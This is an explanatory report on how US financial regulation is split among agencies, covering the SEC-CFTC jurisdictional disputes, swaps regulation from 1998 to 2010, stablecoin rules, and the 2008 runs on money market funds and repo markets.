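# Fragmented US financial regulation and its gaps over shadow banking and crypto assets

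## Who regulates what in American finance, and why

Nine federal agencies, the states and a number of industry bodies with legal powers over their own members share the regulation of finance in the United States. No agency is in charge of the whole system. Each has authority over particular kinds of firm or product, and Congress set up several of them after a crisis, the oldest in 1863 and the newest in 2010. The arrangement is usually called "fragmented". *Financial Regulation* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, uses the word to mean that more than one agency works in the same broad area.

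Fragmentation can produce overlaps, where several agencies supervise the same firm, and gaps, where none does. A regulatory perimeter is the boundary between the firms or activities that a set of rules covers and those it does not. Each agency has its own perimeter, and a gap is whatever lies outside all of them.

### The agencies and their triggers

A firm usually comes under an agency's regulation because it needs a credential from that agency. Most financial business requires a charter, licence or registration, and whoever grants it also sets its conditions, as Labonte (2023) explains in *Who Regulates Whom?*, a guide for members of Congress.

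| Regulator | Legal fact that brings a firm or product under it | Began |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | A national bank charter, or a federal charter as a thrift (a savings institution, originally for home loans) | 1863 |
| Federal Reserve | A state-chartered bank's decision to join the Federal Reserve System; a company's ownership of a bank | 1913 |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Federal deposit insurance; it is also the main federal supervisor of state banks outside the Federal Reserve System | 1933 |
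| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Sale of a security to the public; business as a stock exchange, broker-dealer, investment fund or larger investment adviser | 1934 |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | A federal credit union charter, or federal insurance of a state credit union | 1970 |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Business in futures and most swaps (contracts whose payments depend on a price, rate or default) | 1974 |
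| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Sale of financial products to consumers; it examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and some nonbank lenders | 2010 |
| State regulators | A state bank charter, an insurance licence, a money transmitter's licence | Varies |
| Self-regulatory organizations | Membership, which many brokers and dealers need in order to do business | Varies |

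The two remaining federal agencies, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Farm Credit Administration, each oversee a small group of lenders that Congress chartered for housing and farming.

A self-regulatory organization is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for securities brokers and dealers, and the National Futures Association does it for their counterparts in futures. Both are private and funded by industry fees. The SEC or the CFTC can override them, but they do much of the daily policing of brokers.

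Several of these regulators can oversee a single corporate group. Labonte gives the example of a holding company that owns a national bank, a securities dealer and a consumer lender. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding company, the OCC supervises the bank, the SEC supervises the dealer, and the CFPB may supervise the lender. If the bank also trades derivatives, the CFTC has some authority over that trading.

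### The problems behind the mandates

Before the Civil War, American banks held state charters and printed their own notes, which often traded below face value far from the bank that issued them. In 1863, Congress created a national bank charter to establish a uniform currency, and the OCC to supervise the banks that held it. National banks had to back their notes with federal bonds, so the law also helped pay for the war. States continued to charter banks, and a new bank still chooses between a state and a national charter, which determines who supervises it.

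The Panic of 1907 led Congress to found the Federal Reserve in 1913 as a central bank that could lend to banks short of cash. Its creation did not prevent the waves of bank failures in the early 1930s. The Banking Act of 1933 addressed depositors' fear of losing their money by creating the FDIC, which would repay small savers if their bank failed. The act also barred deposit-taking banks from most securities dealing, a separation that Congress had largely undone by 1999.

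The stock market crash of 1929 had exposed a different problem. Investors had bought stocks and bonds from sellers who told them little about the securities or lied. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sell securities to the public to register them and publish the relevant facts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC to enforce that law and to oversee exchanges and brokers. Stock exchanges had been setting their own rules for well over a century, and Congress added federal oversight to that system instead of replacing it. This is why self-regulation plays such a large role in securities and almost none in banking.

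Insurance regulation stayed with the states because the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia*, in the 1860s, that insurance was not interstate commerce, so the federal government could not regulate it. The Court effectively reversed itself in 1944, which put state insurance law in doubt. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which preserved the states' power to regulate and tax insurers and exempted the industry from federal antitrust law. The states have supervised insurers' solvency, policies and sales ever since.

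### Rules about solvency and rules about honesty

The rules differ because the agencies were founded to solve different problems. Prudential regulation is the set of rules and supervision meant to keep a financial firm solvent and able to pay. A bank must have enough capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors do) and enough cash or easily sold assets to meet withdrawals. Examiners check the bank's loans and gather confidential information. If they object to what they find, the supervisor can halt a line of lending, withdraw the bank's charter or insurance, or seize the bank.

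Disclosure rules require a firm to describe its risks but don't limit them. A company that sells shares to the public must publish its finances and the risks it faces. If it then loses everything in a way it warned about, it hasn't broken securities law. Conduct rules govern how firms treat customers and act in markets, and they forbid fraud, price manipulation and insider trading. The SEC and the CFTC mostly use these two kinds of rules, and the CFPB applies its own versions to consumer loans, cards and accounts.

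Securities firms face one rule that looks prudential. Since 1975 the SEC has required brokers and dealers to hold more capital than they need to stay solvent. But Labonte points out that the rule is meant to make failures orderly, so that a failing broker stops trading while it can still pay its customers. The SEC cannot seize a weakening firm or push it into a merger, as a bank supervisor can. Labonte attributes the difference to how much public money is at stake. The government has promised to repay insured depositors but has promised investors very little, so it has less reason to control the risks investors take.

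### Sorting by charter, by product, or not at all

Institution-based regulation assigns a regulator by the firm's charter or licence. Product-based regulation assigns one by the legal category of the instrument, such as security, future or insurance policy. American law does both, and official descriptions of the system differ. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), jurisdiction over institutions typically follows charter type, not function. GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2004) describes the system as "functional", with the SEC regulating brokers whether they belong to a bank's parent company or an investment bank.

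The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they use "function" differently. In the 2004 review, it means a legal line of business, such as banking, brokerage or futures. The Congressional Research Service uses it to mean what a product does economically. An instrument can serve the same economic purpose as a bank deposit but legally be a share in a fund, which puts it under the SEC. Most of the gaps in American regulation arise where a product's legal category doesn't match its economic use.

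Some countries have tried a third design, a single regulator for banks, brokers and insurers. Britain had one by 2004 but divided the job again in 2013 between a prudential authority and a conduct authority. A single regulator ends disputes over which agency oversees a firm, but the legislature must still set the perimeter by deciding which activities need a licence.

When several sets of rules are available, firms can engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means changing a product's form or a firm's charter to get lighter rules without changing the economic substance. GAO reported in 2016 that, before the Dodd-Frank reform law of 2010, advocates of a consumer bureau had complained that banks could choose a charter to get the most accommodating supervisor. Regulators and firms also told GAO that competition among supervisors encourages new ideas and lets a business find a supervisor suited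 to its operations, and state officials added that a second regulator can act when the first is slow. When a bank switches supervisors, outsiders will often struggle to tell whether it wants a better-suited supervisor or a weaker one.

Some gaps in regulation are deliberate. No American agency regulates the foreign exchange market as such, and the securities laws of the 1930s exempted Treasury bonds. Other gaps appear when somebody invents a product that fits no existing category. A firm needs a charter before it can take insured deposits, but it can start selling a novel instrument at once, and an agency must then show that the instrument falls within its jurisdiction. Labonte, writing about crypto, notes that enforcement cases take much time and staff and reach one product at a time, so similar products may stay on sale. An industry can therefore grow large before anyone settles who regulates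 it.

### Why short-term funding invites runs

Banks make loans that come due over years, using deposits that can be withdrawn on any day. A bank might hold $10 in cash and $90 in sound five-year loans, funded by $90 of deposits and $10 of the owners' capital. In an ordinary week, the cash covers every withdrawal. But if a rumour leads all the depositors to withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, perhaps for 80 cents on the dollar. The sale raises $72, so with its $10 in cash the bank has $82 to repay $90 of deposits. The last depositors in line lose $8 in total.

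If no depositors had run on the bank, none would have lost money. But a depositor who expects others to run does best to run first, even if they know the bank's loans are good, so fear of a run is enough to cause the loss.

Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral, lets a bank raise cash without dumping its loans. Both protections have drawbacks. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money, so a reckless bank can attract deposits almost as easily as a careful one, and the losses fall on an insurance fund that can draw up to $100 billion from the Treasury if bank premiums fall short. Supervision replaces the scrutiny that depositors no longer provide. Insured banks get both the safety net and supervision because insurance alone would subsidize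 risk, while supervision alone would still leave depositors with a reason to run.

In shadow banking, firms outside bank supervision fund long-term assets with short-term debt, as banks do. Official bodies now tend to call this non-bank financial intermediation, a broader and more neutral term. The lender in the example above would be just as fragile if it had borrowed its $90 overnight from investors instead of taking deposits, but it would then need no bank charter and have no deposit insurance. It would also avoid banks' capital requirements and deposit insurance premiums, which gives firms a lasting incentive to do banking in another legal form.

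### One dollar in three places

Suppose a saver wants to put a dollar somewhere safe and starts with a checking account at a national bank. The bank owes the saver a dollar and may lend the money out for years. The OCC supervises the bank, and the FDIC insures ordinary individual accounts up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. If the bank fails, the FDIC takes it over outside the bankruptcy courts, and the saver gets the dollar back regardless of what happened to the loans.

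The saver might prefer a money market fund, a mutual fund that holds short-term debt such as Treasury bills and usually aims to keep each share worth one dollar. The saver then owns part of a portfolio and has no claim on a bank. The SEC regulates the fund, requiring it to publish its holdings and hold only high-quality, short-term debt. If the saver bought through a broker and the broker fails or steals the shares, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, an industry-funded scheme, covers up to $500,000, but it does not cover a fall in the fund's value. The mismatch between when assets come due and when savers can withdraw is far milder than a bank's, since the fund's assets come due in weeks or months. But the saver can still ask for the money today and has no federal insurance.

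The third choice is a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Stablecoins developed largely under state licences. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 created a federal regime for them, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026). Issuers must hold at least a dollar of reserves for each dollar of coins, in assets such as cash, bank deposits, short-dated Treasury bills and government money market funds. A bank's regulator also supervises any subsidiary of the bank that issues stablecoins. The OCC supervises nonbank issuers, but those with less than $10 billion of coins outstanding may instead choose a state regime that federal officials have found substantially similar to the federal one. Under the act, these coins are neither securities nor commodities, so they fall outside the product categories of the SEC and the CFTC.

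Stablecoin holders have no federal insurance either. The law instead protects them with a reserve and a claim ahead of all others if the issuer goes bankrupt. The FDIC (2026) has proposed that issuers under its supervision should generally redeem coins within two business days, and that insurance on a reserve's bank deposits should not pass through to coin holders. Reserve money in a large bank account could therefore be at risk if the bank failed, even though a saver's insured deposit at the same bank would be safe.

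Most of this protection is not yet in force. The act takes effect 18 months after its signing or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first (OCC, 2026). The OCC issued its final rule only in October 2026, effective January 18, 2027 (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The Federal Reserve was still seeking comments on its proposed rules in September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*).

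Banks and money market funds can pay savers interest or its equivalent, but the act forbids stablecoin issuers to do so, a concession to banks that feared losing deposits. The ban did not mention crypto exchanges, which could pay their customers in the issuer's place. According to Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026), the OCC's final rule bars exchanges from paying customers merely for holding coins but leaves other rewards possible case by case, and the American Bankers Association objected within hours.

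## The line between the SEC and the CFTC, from 1974 to the swaps law of 2010

A futures contract is a standardized promise to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a future date. A miller who needs wheat in September can buy September futures in May and know the cost in advance, while a speculator takes the risk that the price will move. Few traders deliver any wheat, because most cancel their position by making the opposite trade before the date, so they gain or lose only the change in price.

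Federal regulation of futures began with grain in 1922. Until the 1970s, the Agriculture Department's Commodity Exchange Authority enforced it, and only for commodities that Congress had listed by name. *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of 1974* (Purcell and Valdez, 1976) explains why this arrangement became inadequate. The government had long held large stocks of crops and sold from them when prices rose. As the stocks ran down, prices swung more widely, and both merchants and speculators bought more futures. Trading reached $598 billion in 1975. Newspapers had accused the Authority of lax policing, and the list omitted some of the fastest-growing markets, such as coffee, sugar and foreign currencies.

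The agriculture committees of both houses wanted reform but disagreed about who should carry it out. The House committee preferred to leave futures regulation with the Agriculture Department. The Senate committee saw a conflict of interest, because a department responsible for raising farm incomes would be policing markets that help set food prices. They compromised on an independent commission, the CFTC, with a liaison office inside the department. Congress created the commission in October 1974, and it took over futures regulation in April 1975.

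### What "exclusive jurisdiction" meant

The 1974 act replaced the list of crops with a definition of "commodity" that covered any good, service, right or interest once futures on it were traded, except onions, whose futures Congress had banned in 1958. A government bond could now be a commodity. The act also gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures, which shut out the SEC and the states. The Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, had led the lobbying for a single regulator.

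Futures also had to trade on an exchange that the CFTC had approved. Classifying an instrument as a future therefore determined which agency regulated it and made it illegal to trade anywhere except on a CFTC-approved exchange. Most of the later disputes concerned this second effect.

Congress's agriculture committees still oversee the CFTC, although interest rates now matter far more to its markets than wheat. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) attributes this oversight partly to the market's origins in farming. The committees write the CFTC's governing law and periodically renew its authorization for funding, often changing its powers when they do. Other committees oversee the SEC, so a change to the line between the agencies must pass through both sets of committees.

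Oversight of finance also brings committee members donations from financial firms. The Intercept (2019) found that the American Bankers Association and the four banks that dominated the swaps market gave agriculture committee members $218,000 in the 2006 election cycle and more than $370,000 in 2011–12. The donations show how much the banks valued the committees' goodwill, but not that the money changed any votes. Farmers remain a constituency too. *CFTC Chair Signals Deregulatory Shift* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the CFTC's chairman told its Agricultural Advisory Committee that commodity markets were too heavily regulated, and that members debated whether agriculture had any use for prediction markets.

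### Options on Ginnie Mae securities

The first court case concerned certificates backed by home loans. Mortgage lenders pool government-backed loans and sell certificates that pass the borrowers' payments on to investors. The Government National Mortgage Association, or Ginnie Mae, guarantees the payments, but a certificate still loses value when interest rates rise. In October 1975 the Chicago Board of Trade began selling futures on the certificates, which let holders pass that risk to speculators. By 1981 it was selling 2.3 million contracts a year, each covering $100,000 of mortgages, for a total of about $229 billion.

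The certificates were securities, and futures contracts on them made them commodities as well. In 1975 the SEC's chairman warned that the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction might cast doubt on the SEC's authority over stock options. The SEC asked Congress that year and again in 1978 to remove securities from the CFTC's jurisdiction, but Congress refused both times.

In February 1981 the SEC allowed the Chicago Board Options Exchange to trade options on Ginnie Mae certificates. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price, so it can protect against changes in interest rates much as a future does. The Board of Trade sued because the options would compete with a very profitable product of its own. It had a strong argument because the CFTC had suspended most commodity options in June 1978 over widespread fraud, and Congress had then written the suspension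 into law.

In *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC* (1982), the Seventh Circuit sided with the Board of Trade. The majority reasoned that the options "involved" the existing futures, because both served the same purpose and their prices would affect each other. The CFTC therefore had sole jurisdiction over the options, and its ban applied to them. The majority added that the options were not securities. The ruling meant that nobody could sell the product, although the SEC had approved it and mortgage bankers and Ginnie Mae had welcomed it.

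The agencies had already settled the matter between themselves in late 1981, when their chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Phillip Johnson of the CFTC, agreed that the SEC would regulate options on securities and the CFTC would regulate options on futures. The dissenting judge in *Board of Trade v. Securities and Exchange Commission* complained that the ruling threw this agreement into disarray. The majority replied that agencies cannot reassign their powers by contract. Congress then enacted the agreement, known as the Shad-Johnson Accord, almost word for word in 1982.

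The Accord also allowed the CFTC to approve futures on broad stock indexes, such as the S&P 500. But a future on one company's stock is a close substitute for the stock itself, and the Accord banned such futures, along with those on narrow indexes of a few stocks. The ban postponed the question of who should regulate them, and it lasted 18 years.

### A product that was both

The Accord settled the status of options but did not change the exclusivity rule. In February 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade "index participations", and two other exchanges followed. A buyer paid the current value of a stock index in cash, received payments matching the dividends on the stocks in the index, and could cash out at the index's value on a set day each quarter. If one unit was worth 100 times the index, a buyer who paid $30,000 when the index was at 300 would collect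 $33,000 if it was at 330 on cash-out day.

To the buyer, this looked like a share in a mutual fund, but no fund existed. The money came from a seller who, like the seller of an index future, had promised to pay the value of the index on a future date and did not have to own any stock. The SEC considered the product a security because of what buyers got, while the CFTC considered it a future because of what sellers promised.

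The SEC approved index participations in April 1989, trading began in May, and the futures exchanges sued. In the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), Judge Frank Easterbrook concluded that an index participation was "no less a future than it is a security, and no more". The court could not simply defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, as courts usually did, because the two agencies had read two laws in opposite ways and both readings were reasonable. It instead applied the exclusivity rule, which gave the CFTC sole authority over any future that was not an option on a security, even if it was also a security. The court therefore set aside the SEC's approval.

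The SEC had objected that the futures exchanges had no plans to offer the product, so a ruling in their favour would kill it. When asked, the SEC's lawyer said the CFTC could have approved the same product in 1987 but no longer could by 1989, because the SEC had claimed jurisdiction first. Easterbrook found nothing in either law that gave jurisdiction to whichever agency acted first. He accepted that his ruling let the futures exchanges block a competitor, but he expected somebody to offer the product if investors wanted it.

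Investors later got a similar product in a different legal form. In 1993 the American Stock Exchange, one of the three exchanges that had lost, listed the first American exchange-traded fund. The fund held the stocks of the S&P 500, and its shares traded all day. Because it owned actual stock, it was plainly a security. The line between the agencies had delayed the product, changed its design, and added legal fees, but I see no sign in the record that it left investors unprotected.

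### Single-stock futures under two regulators

Congress lifted the ban on single-stock futures in December 2000 and made exchanges that listed them answer to both the SEC and the CFTC, which had to write the main rules together. The agencies also had to enforce the line between narrow index futures, which they regulated jointly, and broad ones, which stayed with the CFTC alone. An index counts as narrow if, for example, it has nine or fewer stocks or one stock makes up more than 30% of its weight. A rise in one company's share price can therefore move a contract from CFTC regulation to joint regulation.

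OneChicago, a joint venture of Chicago's main exchanges, opened in November 2002. A joint SEC and CFTC rule required its customers to put down 20% of a contract's value as margin, the deposit that covers possible losses. The rule was meant to keep the futures in line with stock options, but futures on broad indexes usually required much less margin. OneChicago asked for a cut to 15% in 2008. The SEC and CFTC adopted it in October 2020, after OneChicago had closed in September.

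Settling one number took twelve years, probably in part because two commissions had to agree. The closure is weaker evidence against shared jurisdiction. By 2002 investors could already bet on single stocks through options and privately negotiated swaps, so the product might have struggled under any regulator.

### Swaps before 1998

Swaps, unlike futures, were mostly private deals between two parties. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a floating interest rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a dealer a fixed 6% a year on $10 million and to receive the floating rate. If the floating rate is 8% for the year, the dealer owes the company a net $200,000, which covers the extra interest on the company's loan. The two sides never exchange the $10 million, which traders call the notional amount, and it greatly exceeds what either side stands to lose.

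The company could get much the same protection by selling interest-rate futures on an exchange. That similarity created a legal problem as the swaps market grew in the 1980s. The CFTC did not claim jurisdiction over swaps, but a court might still decide that they were futures, and a party losing money on a swap would have had good reason to argue that they were. Because swaps did not trade on a CFTC-regulated exchange, such a ruling would have made them illegal, and trillions of dollars of contracts might have been unenforceable, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

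The CFTC tried to remove the risk. In 1989 it announced that it would not regulate qualifying swaps, and in 1993 it formally exempted them under a power Congress had granted the year before. The exemption covered customized contracts between large or sophisticated parties and kept the rules against fraud and manipulation. But the CFTC had no power to waive the Accord's ban on single-stock futures, so a swap on one company's shares was still illegal if swaps were futures.

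GAO warned in 1994 that swap dealers affiliated with securities firms and insurers escaped most federal supervision. Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy that year after losing about $1.5 billion on investments that included derivatives, but Congress did not act.

### The fight over the 1998 concept release

In May 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, issued a concept release, a request for comment that comes before any proposed rule. In the release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the commission asked whether its 1993 exemption still suited the market. It raised possible rules on dealers' capital, sales practices, record-keeping and reporting, and also ways to loosen the exemption. It promised that new restrictions would apply only to future contracts. It put the notional value of the main interest-rate and currency contracts at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, two and a half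 times the level at the end of 1994. Their market value was perhaps 3% of that, or $860 billion.

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt said the same day that they had "grave concerns". In June they asked Congress to bar the CFTC temporarily from writing new rules on swaps. POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, a watchdog group's account based on Clinton Library records, describes officials also lobbying privately to keep the CFTC out of swaps regulation.

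Both sides testified to the Senate Agriculture Committee on July 30. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, Summers argued that merely considering new rules cast doubt on existing swaps, especially those based on shares, because the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were futures. He said that dealers were holding back and business was starting to move abroad, but his evidence was thin, and he described some of it as anecdotal. He also saw little need for new rules, because the parties were mostly large institutions able to look after themselves, many already had a regulator, and nobody could corner interest rates as they might corner wheat.

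In *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) replied that the market had outgrown the exemption. Some swaps had become nearly standard products, and less experienced buyers had entered the market. She cited a GAO count of 360 substantial losses by derivatives users, 58% of which reportedly involved complaints about dealers' sales practices. She also quoted Greenspan, who had told Congress a week earlier that derivatives losses would "mushroom" in the next serious downturn, though he evidently did not think that this called for CFTC regulation.

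Born had already agreed to propose no new swap rules before Congress returned in 1999, and Congress imposed a short moratorium in autumn 1998. That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held a huge portfolio of swaps, nearly collapsed. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees then asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the heads of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, SEC and CFTC, to study the market.

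### The 2000 law, for and against

Born had left office by the time the group reported in November 1999. The Treasury Department's *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Over-the-Counter Derivatives Report* records that the group's recommendations were unanimous, so the CFTC now supported limits on its own authority. The group wanted Congress to exclude swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, signed on December 21, 2000, excluded financial swaps between "eligible contract participants", which included financial institutions and other large or wealthy parties. It also barred the SEC from imposing preventive rules on swaps on securities, though the SEC could still pursue fraud. The act exempted much private dealing in energy and metals too, although the argument that nobody could corner the market was weaker for those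 commodities.

The case for legal certainty was strong because businesses need to know that a contract is enforceable. The Accord prevented the CFTC from giving that assurance for swaps on shares, so only Congress could provide it. The act also made it easier to set up clearinghouses for swaps. A clearinghouse stands between the two parties, collects margin from both and pays if one defaults.

But Congress could have made swaps enforceable and still required dealers to report them or hold capital against them. A sophisticated bank may not need protection from another bank, but the creditors of both can suffer if a swap ruins one of them. Some buyers were also not sophisticated. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, a critique by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, contrasts the working group's confidence in sophisticated parties with Orange County's losses. Dealers also made limited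 use of their freedom to clear swaps. At the end of 2007, clearinghouses guaranteed only about 16% of interest-rate derivatives, by the industry's own estimate.

The market for privately traded derivatives grew after the act. Figures from the Congressional Research Service imply that its notional value was about $95 trillion worldwide in 2000. By June 2008 it was $684 trillion. This series is broader than the CFTC's 1998 figure, so the two are not directly comparable. Some of the growth would have happened under any law, since the market had been expanding quickly for years and much of it was abroad.

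The most serious harm came in 2008, when several large institutions, including the insurer AIG, lost heavily on derivatives. Lenders became wary of everyone because no central record showed who owed what to whom. A reporting rule of the kind Born had raised would have addressed that problem, though it would not by itself have stopped anyone from entering swaps that lost money.

### The 2010 split

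Congress closed the gap in July 2010 with Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act. Dealers had to register and report their swaps to a database, and standardized swaps generally had to go through a clearinghouse and trade on an exchange or similar platform. Companies that use swaps to hedge ordinary business risks could opt out of clearing. The notional value of the world market rose from $592 trillion at the end of 2008 to $648 trillion at the end of 2011. By the end of 2023, clearing had spread to about 76% of interest-rate derivatives.

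Congress kept both agencies and divided swaps between them along much the same line that Shad and Johnson had drawn for stock futures. The SEC received "security-based swaps", which depend on a single security or loan, one company's default or a narrow index. The CFTC received nearly everything else, including swaps on interest rates and on broad indexes, such as one that covers defaults by 100 companies. A bank that deals in both kinds of swap must register with both agencies.

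The CFTC's first swap dealers registered under the 2010 law at the end of 2012, but the SEC did not require dealers in security-based swaps to register until late 2021. For almost nine years, a dealer could sell protection against one company's default without registering for that business, though it needed a CFTC registration to deal in swaps on an index that included the same company.

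## Runs on money market funds and repo lenders in 2008

Unlike swaps, money market funds had a federal regulator, the SEC, from the start. It approved their central promise that every share would be worth one dollar, but regulated them as mutual funds even though savers used them as bank accounts. In September 2008 investors ran on the funds much as depositors had run on banks in the early 1930s.

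### A way around the cap on deposit interest

The Banking Act of 1933 barred banks from paying interest on checking accounts and had the Federal Reserve cap the interest on savings accounts. The savings cap, part of a rule called Regulation Q, was about 5% for most of the 1970s, while inflation at times drove the yield on Treasury bills well above it. Few households could afford the bills, because the smallest cost $10,000. Money market funds pooled small savers' money and gave them that yield, less a fee. InvestmentNews' *Inside the panic at Reserve Management* dates the pioneering fund, from a New York firm called Reserve, to 1970.

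Money market funds grew from about $4 billion in the late 1970s to $76.4 billion in 1980, according to *Regulating the Shadow Banking System* (Gorton and Metrick, 2010). In 1982 Congress let banks offer money market accounts with no cap on interest rates, and these took in $300 billion within three months. The funds had lost their original advantage over banks but kept growing, to $1.8 trillion by 2000 and a peak of $3.8 trillion in 2008. Many of their customers were companies and institutions with far more cash than the $100,000 that deposit insurance then covered. The funds also didn't have to pay insurance premiums or hold capital as banks did.

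A mutual fund normally has to price its shares every day at the market value of its holdings, so money market funds needed the SEC's permission to keep their shares at one dollar. The SEC gave individual funds permission in the late 1970s and wrote a general rule, Rule 2a-7, in 1983. A fund that held only high-quality, short-term debt could value each security at its cost plus the interest earned so far, regardless of daily price changes. It could then sell and redeem shares at one dollar as long as their market value stayed within half a cent of that.

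The rule did not require funds to hold capital against losses, and their shares were uninsured, so even a small loss gave shareholders a reason to leave early. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and its assets are worth $99.60. Holders of 50 shares redeem them for $50. The other 50 shares now have $49.60 behind them, or 99.2 cents each, and the fund can no longer round its share price up to a dollar, which the industry calls "breaking the buck".

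In 1981, Federal Reserve Chairman Paul Volcker asked Congress to impose reserve requirements on money market funds whose shares worked like checking accounts, but Congress did not. He mainly wanted to make competition with banks fairer and monetary policy easier to run.

### From a saver to a mortgage

By 2007 a saver's dollar might pass through several firms before it reached a homebuyer. The mortgage lender sold the loan to a trust, which pooled it with others and issued mortgage-backed securities. Money market funds bought some of these securities and also lent to other firms that held them.

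Much of this lending took the form of repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back at a higher price. A securities dealer might sell a fund $100 of mortgage securities for $98 and buy them back the next day for $98 plus a day's interest. The haircut is the percentage by which the loan falls short of the collateral's market value, here 2%. It protects the fund if the dealer defaults and the securities have lost value.

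Bankruptcy law made repo more attractive. Most creditors of a bankrupt firm must wait for a court, but a repo lender can sell the collateral at once. Congress gave lenders this right in 1984 for Treasury securities and a few other safe assets, and extended it in 2005 to any stock, bond or other security. Gorton and Metrick consider this right crucial to the growth of shadow banking, because it let a large investor treat a repo almost like an insured deposit.

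Money funds also bought asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt issued by shell companies called conduits. Conduits usually held loans and securities for a bank. They had about $1.4 trillion of assets just before the crisis, and more than half of the paper they issued each day came due within four days. The sponsoring bank typically promised to provide cash if investors stopped buying the paper.

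Bank regulators required little capital for these guarantees. A bank had to hold $8 of capital against $100 of ordinary business loans on its own books. In 2004 the federal bank regulators let banks leave the assets of their conduits out of this calculation, even where new accounting rules put the conduits on the banks' balance sheets. For a guarantee of a year or less, they counted only 10% of the amount, so a bank that guaranteed $100 of loans in a conduit needed 80 cents of capital. The previous rule had required no capital for such guarantees.

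No single regulator was responsible for the whole chain:

| Link | Who oversaw it before the crisis |
|---|---|
| Saver to money market fund | SEC |
| Fund to securities dealer, through repo | SEC for both parties; bank supervisors for the two banks that handled much of the paperwork |
| Fund to conduit, through commercial paper | SEC for the fund; nobody for the conduit itself, though bank supervisors oversaw its sponsor |
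| Trust that issued mortgage securities | SEC, for disclosure only |
| Mortgage lender | Federal bank and thrift supervisors or the states, depending on the lender's charter |

*Shadow Banking*, a 2010 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, describes longer chains of up to seven steps, and sometimes more, each with its own type of firm and funding. Car loans usually needed three steps. Subprime mortgages, made to borrowers with weak credit, typically needed all seven because they required more repackaging before a money fund could buy them.

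### How large shadow banking was

Pozsar and colleagues put the liabilities of shadow banking at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, against about $14 trillion for traditional banks. The shadow banking figure includes the liabilities at every step of the chain, so the same money can count several times, and they warn against reading it as the amount of credit that shadow banks supplied. If a saver puts $100 into a money fund, the fund buys $100 of commercial paper from a conduit, and the conduit buys $100 of mortgage securities, the total rises by $300 although only $100 has reached borrowers. They also calculated a smaller, net figure that removes some of this duplication.

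The $22 trillion also includes the debts and guaranteed mortgage securities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two congressionally chartered mortgage companies with their own federal regulator. The estimate therefore measures how much bank-like finance lacked full bank protections, but gives little indication of how much lacked a regulator.

### How a rising haircut forces sales

A dealer must cover the haircut with its own money, so the most securities it can finance is its equity divided by the haircut. With $2 of equity and a 2% haircut, a dealer can hold $100 of securities by borrowing $98. If lenders raise the haircut to 10%, the same $2 supports only $20 of securities. Unless the dealer finds other funding, it must sell $80 of its securities to repay lenders.

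No lender has to refuse a loan for this to happen, but the effect on the dealer is the same as a mass withdrawal of deposits. The sales can also reduce the dealer's equity. If it sells the $80 of securities for 1% less than the market price, it loses 80 cents. Its remaining $1.20 of equity supports only $12 of securities at a 10% haircut, so it has to sell again. If it sells them for 2.5% less, it loses all its equity. Prices also fall for other dealers who hold similar securities, which gives their lenders reason to raise haircuts.

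### The dispute over the run on repo

Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, argue that the panic of 2007–2008 was largely a run on repo. They found that the average haircut on nine classes of collateral, excluding Treasury securities, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. In their example, a 20% haircut in a $10 trillion market would leave borrowers $2 trillion short.

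Haircuts on investment-grade corporate bonds averaged less than 1% over 2008, while those on subprime and other hard-to-price securities averaged 68%. Lenders stopped accepting some kinds of collateral altogether, which amounts to a 100% haircut. The index averages all classes with equal weight because nobody knows how much of each was in use, so it cannot measure how much funding dealers lost.

The haircuts also came from only the part of the market in which dealers traded directly with one another. Money funds mostly lent in the tri-party market, where a clearing bank, either JPMorgan Chase or Bank of New York Mellon, held the collateral and settled the trade. *Repo Runs* (Copeland, Martin and Walker, 2011) uses confidential daily data on this market from July 2008 onwards. Haircuts on government securities, which made up about 82% of the collateral, did not change. Haircuts on all other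 collateral rose only from about 5% to 7%.

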